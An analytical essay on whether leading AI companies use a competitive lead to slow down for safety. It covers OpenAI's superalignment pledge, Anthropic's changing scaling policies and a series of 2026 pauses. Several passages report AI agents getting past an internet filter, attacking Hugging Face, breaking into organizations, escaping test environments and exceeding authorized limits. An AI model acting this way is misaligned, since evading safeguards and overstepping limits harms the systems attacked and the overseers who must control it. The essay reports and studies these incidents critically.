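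The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for longer than later models, and by 2025 the lead was changing hands every few weeks. This fits the claim that a longer lead makes room for more testing, but it doesn't prove it, because OpenAI also had other reasons to test GPT-4 for longer. The model was a larger step than most of its successors, and OpenAI had less experience at the time. Even in 2022, OpenAI spent the time mostly on making one product safer to sell. It left the larger problem, how to align systems more capable than their makers, until well into its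 year in the lead.

### A fifth of the computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on a problem it called superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research, would lead the team. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years by building an automated researcher of about human ability and using it to do alignment work. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the four years.

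No other frontrunner had made such a specific promise, and OpenAI made it when its lead was clearest. The promise didn't require the company to slow down, because the other 80% could still go toward new models. But it would have given a numerical answer to the third of the four questions, what a leader does with its time.

The promised 20% was smaller than it looked because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies were adding chips very quickly. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get each year.

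The team did publish research, including a December 2023 study of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. GPT-4, supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The experiment was an analogy for people supervising systems smarter than themselves.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into the four-year plan. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never got close to the promised 20%. Fortune's sources had a grievance, but Leike made much the same complaint under his own name.

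When American senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company. But in its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence. Under the broader reading, the 20% could include work it would have had to do anyway, such as stopping its current products from giving harmful answers. Nobody outside the company can check whether it kept the pledge under either reading, since OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

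OpenAI knew it was clearly ahead when it made this promise. It didn't slow down, and Leike's team got much less computing power than people expected. By the spring of 2024 rivals had caught up with GPT-4, so Leike's team was asking for chips that other teams at OpenAI needed to regain the lead.

### OpenAI's rules about its rivals

OpenAI had made a more radical promise in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

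This is a promise by a follower, but it could still help a leader a great deal. In the earlier example of a leader with two rivals, the leader could pause for nine months instead of three if its domestic rival stopped too. A rival that joined the leader would help even more, because it would bring its chips and researchers.

The clause's weakness is that the follower decides whether the leader deserves help. OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and its staff and investors would lose a great deal by agreeing. It has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to a merger in November 2023, when its board had just dismissed Altman and, according to Reuters, approached Amodei about combining the company with Anthropic. The board was trying to rescue its own company, and Amodei declined.

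In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need before release. The new version says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

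These conditions would stop a company from abandoning its safeguards altogether, but they let its standard fall to just above the worst competitor's. They also give the most freedom to a company in a close race, since a company far ahead is unlikely to find that a rival has released something equally dangerous. A leader would therefore stay under the full rules for longer, though OpenAI didn't write the framework for that purpose.

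### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's rules changed most, and the changes are easier to follow because the company publishes every version. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods.

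The procedures came in levels, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter rules for more dangerous models. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power had grown fourfold, with tests designed to give warning well before the danger point. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, training had to stop until Anthropic either found that the warning was a false alarm or put the safeguards in place.

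Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and would use the pause to build the missing safeguards while customers kept their existing models. It wrote in a footnote that the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

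Anthropic's policy didn't mention a lead, so the company would have had to stop regardless of its position in the race. That is a stronger promise than the one advocates of spending a lead rely on. Read literally, the policy could have taken Anthropic out of the race.

### How the exceptions grew

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a similar promise. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

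Five months later Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the rule that training must pause if a new model needed stronger security than the company had. But before pausing, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance and were faster to introduce, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who managed the policy, approved them. The company thought it would rarely need anything stricter.

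The first policy had used a reckless rival as an example of what didn't excuse Anthropic, but the second accepted that excuse, with conditions. According to a new footnote, if another company passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act.

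Anthropic also weakened other promises as they came due. In 2023 it had said it would define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard had covered insiders, except for highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said that so few employees could steal a model that they barely changed the risk. That may be right, but the timing suggests that a company will look hardest for flaws in a rule just before the rule would constrain it.

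Anthropic (2026) credits its old policy with pushing the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish similar frameworks within months. Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard at what it calls a reasonable cost. So the threat of a pause led to safety work without an actual pause, at least while the safeguards were achievable. This is Anthropic's own account, though outsiders can see the filters working.

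As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained both the pause rule and the footnote on rivals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the next threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

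### Version 3.0 and the promise to a leader

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, has one list of what the company will do regardless of what others do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is mostly safeguards the company already has, plus reports and research goals. The second includes protecting models from theft by well-resourced attackers and making a strong argument that AI systems won't sabotage their developers. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the second list on its own.

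Anthropic has dropped its old threshold for AI research, which was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. A model now counts as "highly capable" if it could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic judges this by whether the model could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of Anthropic's promise to stop. The case headed "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get one. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

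This is the clearest promise by any AI company to spend a lead on safety. It is a leader's written rule for its own conduct, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote about what a leader could do. It covers development as well as release, unlike Google's decision in 2021 and Anthropic's in 2022.

The same appendix covers two other cases. If every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and will delay until it can. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay. The appendix doesn't cover the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

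| Version | If its safeguards aren't ready | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Use interim measures, otherwise pause training | May lower the required safeguards, if it admits the overall risk and lobbies the government |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay if it has a significant lead, or until it matches careful rivals | No promise to delay unless it has a significant lead |

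A significant lead is probably rare, since the leading American companies are at most about three months apart. If "soon" includes three months, no company could have satisfied the clause in 2026. The policy also doesn't put a number on "significant" or specify whether to measure the lead in time or in progress, two measures that will differ once AI speeds up research.

Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and counts a lead of three months or more as significant. If its rivals keep their pace, it can delay for three months and may then go on, even without a strong argument that the model is safe. The clause limits the delay by the size of the lead, not by how long the safety work takes.

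Anthropic also judges for itself whether it leads. It admits that it will often know too little to tell whether one of these cases has arisen, and will then have to rely on its own judgment. The promise begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody is close, but it ends if Anthropic merely stops believing in its lead. Because the company can't see its rivals' unreleased models, it will seldom have that evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in the policy's risk assessments, and both know that the company can continue if they conclude it isn't far enough ahead.

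American officials who expected a long nuclear monopoly were the least willing to give any of it up. An AI company could make the opposite mistake and underestimate its lead, because a low estimate helps it if it wants to keep going.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places some checks on the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals are dangerous too, it must publish what it knows about those rivals and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. Later versions gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 also made clear that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The July revision still has an appendix on competitors.

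### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's restraint can make the world less safe. If it paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

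The argument follows the formal models, in which a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows loses to a less careful team. It is strongest for a company that is behind or barely ahead. It doesn't apply to a leader with time to spare, which is presumably why Anthropic kept the promise for that case.

Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to use. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more capable models are out by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed a threshold, but it can't do that when the crossing is uncertain.

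A single company may also be unable to put some of the higher-level safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. The US government, meanwhile, has become more interested in competing with China than in safety rules. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

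Williams and Freund, of the think tank GovAI, give a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy removes that incentive but creates one not to declare a significant lead, because doing so now triggers a delay.

### What the critics say

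Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, and might move governments to act. A published report that the risk is too high but the company is going ahead anyway would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency.

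Two specialists who study these policies came to view Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause more favorably after reading further, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. On their account, it could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the 2024 footnote to escape it, or drop it openly, and the last is the most honest. Their defense counts against the claim that leaders will slow down, because they thought the industry's most prominent promise to stop was unlikely to hold even before Anthropic withdrew it.

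Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might do so if rivals weren't keeping similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to pause even if its rivals didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

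Some readers thought this understated what had happened. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had expected a new kind of policy to change almost beyond recognition.

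The commenter's deeper objection was that a company that can rewrite its conditions for pausing whenever it likes hasn't committed to pause. This applies equally to the new clause, because Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The board would be most tempted to do so when a real lead was about to delay the company by months. As one commenter complained, several of the people defending the change also stood to make a great deal of money from the company's growth.

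Others accepted that no company can stop alone but thought Anthropic should have campaigned much harder for rules that bind everyone. One wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable, arguing that political will depends partly on what the leading companies say. Amodei came closer to this in September 2026, when he called for the industry to slow down.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. Anthropic could strengthen the lead clause in the same way by saying how many months count as a significant lead, letting an outside body such as the trust decide whether it has one, and stating how much of its computing power would move to alignment during a delay. At present it promises to delay if it has such a lead, but not what its researchers would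 do during the delay. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows that even a numerical promise can guarantee little.

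## AI companies that slowed down in 2026

Anthropic had the first models of Mythos, a new and more powerful class, in February 2026, the same month it narrowed its promise to slow down. It kept them from the general public until June. Over the following months OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models and dropped a planned release, and in November Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model. Some of these decisions delayed training and others affected release, for different reasons, though headlines called most of them pauses.

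### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic held Mythos back because it could help hackers. The model had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #163*. In April Anthropic gave it to cybersecurity companies under a program called Project Glasswing, so they could patch the world's most important software first.

Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X in October, described in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One was waiting until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were in place. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

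As far as outsiders know, Anthropic made this choice freely. It used the time to work on safeguards against misuse, while its partners repaired their own software. This work limits what customers and criminals can do with a model, but does little to show whether the model can be trusted.

Anthropic also continued its research. In April it released another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #164*, called presumably the most advanced on the market, and its own staff could still use Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Anthropic's own index, in which the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. As with the first Claude in 2022, Anthropic gave up sales and publicity but not research time.

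Amodei's claim about the lost lead is plausible, but he is the only source for how large the lead was. OpenAI ranked first on Epoch AI's index of public models throughout those four months, so if Anthropic was months ahead in February, its lead was not in models available to customers.

The company may also have lacked the chips to offer such a model to everyone. Its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion by early April, and its customers needed computing power. Amodei doesn't give this as a reason, but a shortage would have meant the company gave up less by waiting.

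Other companies copied the practice. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber a similar limited release within days, and in September Google at first restricted its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to people who defend computer systems. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a careful company can get others to follow its example. But defenders had a head start of only about six months. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

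Governments caused other delays that summer. Anthropic had to suspend its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Neither company chose to wait, so these delays are weak evidence of what a frontrunner would do voluntarily. They suggest that the American government can hold up a model within weeks.

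### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On August 18 the company said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Six days after that run restarted, the company began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated as having "critical" hacking ability.

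In the next incident, on September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

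A few days later OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns. This delay had more to do with alignment than any other that year, because the company was worried about what the model itself would do.

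OpenAI kept releasing products after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, it launched a service of always-on agents that ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). It also announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra at agentic coding and professional work for a fifth of the price. By November 26, within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it had released that model's successor, Astra 6.2, along with Sol 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

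OpenAI later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and a month later Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model available. The pause may have delayed OpenAI's response to Opus 5.5, though it can't have caused the release itself, which came two days after the incident.

OpenAI's decisions show that a leading company can halt its most important work within days, even while its rivals carry on, so executives who say that nobody could possibly stop are exaggerating. But a company that stops a training run because an agent has escaped is responding to an emergency. That response is welcome, but we can't infer from it whether the company would pause work that seemed to be going well, which is what spending a lead would usually mean.

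Anthropic reacted to incidents in a similar way. In July it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations. It suspended some of its hacking tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

### Six weeks before the next model

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. He also said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

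The fullest description of what Anthropic is doing with the time comes from Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The work falls into three kinds:

- **Security.** Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so that thieves will find it harder to steal the weights. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own.
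- **Alignment.** It is improving its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses in reinforcement learning, since a task that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. It is also checking whether major new algorithms are safe, and whether people can monitor the resulting models, before it trains with them.
- **Misuse.** It has held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called such setbacks "costly delays".

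This is the only case of the year in which a leading company postponed developing a model without a new incident and did alignment work in the meantime. It comes closer than the Mythos decision to what Amodei meant in 2025 by spending a lead. The delay probably also went further than Anthropic's rules required. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must delay on its own only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it could hardly have had that evidence in November.

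Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the transfers come to roughly 3% of its staff. They must make up a larger share of its researchers, since many employees work in sales and other departments.

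It is less clear how much computing power the alignment researchers will get. In one sample week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If the extra staff have to share the same chips, many will spend the delay waiting for experiments. The postponed training run should free some chips, but the published accounts of the delay don't specify who will get them.

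Six weeks would use up half to two-thirds of a two- or three-month lead if the nearest rival kept its pace and Anthropic made no other progress. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and it can keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning until January.

The research group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a full six-week stop would forgo about as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have in 2025.

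### What Anthropic told investors

A month earlier, in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic had disclosed what seems to be the same delay. The company said in the section on risks that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, and that the delay would last "for more than a month", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

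So the reason it gave investors was security, and alignment became prominent only in Amodei's essay. A company that stops to protect its weights is partly defending its lead, though better security is also a real safety measure because a thief could strip a stolen model of its safeguards. If security needs determined how long the delay lasted, alignment researchers got however much time the security work happened to take.

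The prospectus also shows that Anthropic expects slowing down to be expensive. The company warned that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. The company has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however its business does. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, it told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

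In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found that its business plan depends on getting AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. The six-week delay is a small exception to his first conclusion. A six-month delay would contradict the plan that investors had just bought into.

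Anthropic's founders could still choose to slow down further. They hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. The company presents this as protection for its safety mission. It also means the founders can't say shareholders prevented a further slowdown if Anthropic doesn't make one.

The same filing gave new details of test failures in which four models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. The year's incidents had clearly influenced Amodei, who in September had urged every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. His statement that no incident prompted the delay may still be accurate in the narrow sense that nothing had just gone wrong.

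### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. During the wait, researchers can use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. He calls the rule an experiment, and he wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

If a company trains such a model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps each new model out of capability research for about 8% of that time, and a 90-day wait keeps it out for about half. Researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the difference between the two. The rule therefore slows the company most when the new model is much better than the old one, which is also when the company has the most reason to study it before going on.

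The exemption for safety work matters as much as the length of the wait. For two weeks, the company uses its best model for safety research and not to build the model's successor, which gives safety research a short head start. But the company itself decides which research counts as safety. A better way to train a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, and a team in a hurry could probably describe a good deal of capability work as alignment.

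### What happened to the lead

Mowshowitz reported that Gemini Neon, one of the four models Google released that autumn, had a remarkably positive reception. Anthropic's restraint did not cause Google's gains, because a model whose pretraining had started in November would not have been ready that month. The restraint will affect Anthropic in 2027, when its next model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

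Anthropic still had products during the delay. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz thought Fable 5.2 was the best choice for the hardest and most complex tasks, though he wasn't sure it beat Opus 5.5 for daily use. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay, since Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some of the rise had nothing to do with the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

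| Company and time | What stopped | Main reason | What prompted it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Misuse by hackers | No known incident | Research and other releases |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Safety and security | Attack on Hugging Face | Release of GPT-6 Astra in September |
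| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and some hacking tests | Control of agents | Claude's break-ins | New models |
| OpenAI, from late September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Safety and security | An agent that reached the internet | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
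| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Security, then alignment | No incident, according to Amodei | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

No company in the table gave a shortage of computing power as its reason. OpenAI is the only rival that also stopped training, which it did after an incident, two months before Anthropic's announcement. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

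In October Amodei wrote that his "race to the top" strategy works only for a company at the frontier. In the November essay he adds that it works best for the company in the lead, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he means this, Anthropic could fall from first place to level with its rivals, but not much further, without giving up the strategy. It could therefore spend its lead once, and would need to regain a lead before doing so again.

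### Asking for everyone to slow down

The companies' larger proposals all depend on collective restraint. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, as Bloomberg reported in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July, did not call for a slowdown. It said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

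AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level appear in a country or the world. The group's *AI 2040* scenario starts with an international deal, but here the group suggests it may be better to start with domestic regulation. That would fit the situation of the leading American companies, whose nearest rivals are one another.

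Companies have made some progress on the first of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, which is to put outside evaluators inside each company. Altman promised to match it, and METR spent from August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the commitment, says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators with partial access can still check simple facts, such as when a training run started.

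In the November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and have the power to block them. Models above certain capability levels would need matching improvements in safety and security.

If every American company were required to wait 60 to 90 days, none would lose ground to its nearest rivals by obeying, which would remove the main reason not to wait. Companies outside American law could still gain ground.

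OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before they passed each threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

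It proposed to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

Perplexity would be easy to put into a rule, but it has serious defects. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could comply with a limit on perplexity and still make its model far more capable with reinforcement learning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its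 internal code. A delay in pretraining has a similar gap, because later stages of training could continue.

The larger difference between the two proposals is that Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI wants standards that the companies agree on, with no particular role for governments. OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* explains that part of the aim is to protect cautious companies from losing ground to careless ones. An agreement without checks would do the opposite, because honest companies would obey it and the others would gain on them.

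### Washington and the China argument

The federal government's main response has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on September 29. It calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it has no legal force and does not require companies to delay training their next models. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like his own first one.

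Trump has refused to go further. He argues that a slowdown would give Chinese companies an advantage, and on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His government and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which might help both sides in an emergency but wouldn't show either of them whether the other has slowed down.

Amodei also uses the China argument, rejecting a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He disagrees with Trump about how much of its lead the United States can give up. He thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can restrain China by other means, such as three bills he asks Congress to pass. Mowshowitz thinks the lead leaves even more room for precautions than Amodei says.

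If a company trained a new generation every six months and waited 90 days each time, it would spend about six months of every year waiting. Amodei estimates the lead over China at six to twelve months. The company would lose much less than six months of its lead, because it would keep working with its previous model while it waited. But Trump's objection has some merit if AI systems soon do most of the research, because the difference between one generation and the next would then matter much more.

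Federal policy may still change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and sees growing calls for new restrictions. Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules.

### Doubts about Anthropic's delay

The Tech Trenches post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic wrote the plan, announced the delay, and will decide when its safety work is good enough and whether it has kept the 14-day rule. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

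The same critic accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and I think that is right. But this doesn't show what Anthropic would have done otherwise, because a company can plan to start in November and not be ready until January. Evaluators who already work inside the company could answer much of this objection if Anthropic let them publish the original schedule and the dates of its training runs.

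The timing also looks suspicious. Anthropic made its June proposal days after it filed confidentially for a stock listing, released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and announced the delay 11 days after its shares started trading. Critics call this "doom marketing", or advertising a product by saying how dangerous it is. But Anthropic released new models so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to a release. It also disclosed the delay before the listing, as a risk to the business, which makes marketing a less likely motive.

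Another complaint is that Anthropic asks for strict rules in public and milder ones in private. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could go to court to stop a model, and only by pointing to an imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Two days after the leak, Anthropic said it would change the part about the states. Amodei's essay goes well beyond the draft, but he hasn't yet named a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit.

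Some critics think the approach is far too weak. The Center for AI Safety assembled a coalition that publicly denied that Anthropic is a safe company. After METR's report, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. If Christiano is right, a six-week delay covers roughly an eighth to a quarter of the period he named. That would be worth having if every company stopped, but if only one company delays one stage of training, the most dangerous model might come from another.

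Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposed law but thinks the standard Anthropic is racing to set is "woefully inadequate". His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with sometimes doing the right thing at real cost. In a later post, he added that at other times circumstances forced it to act. The pretraining delay seems to belong to the first group, though its cost is still unknown.

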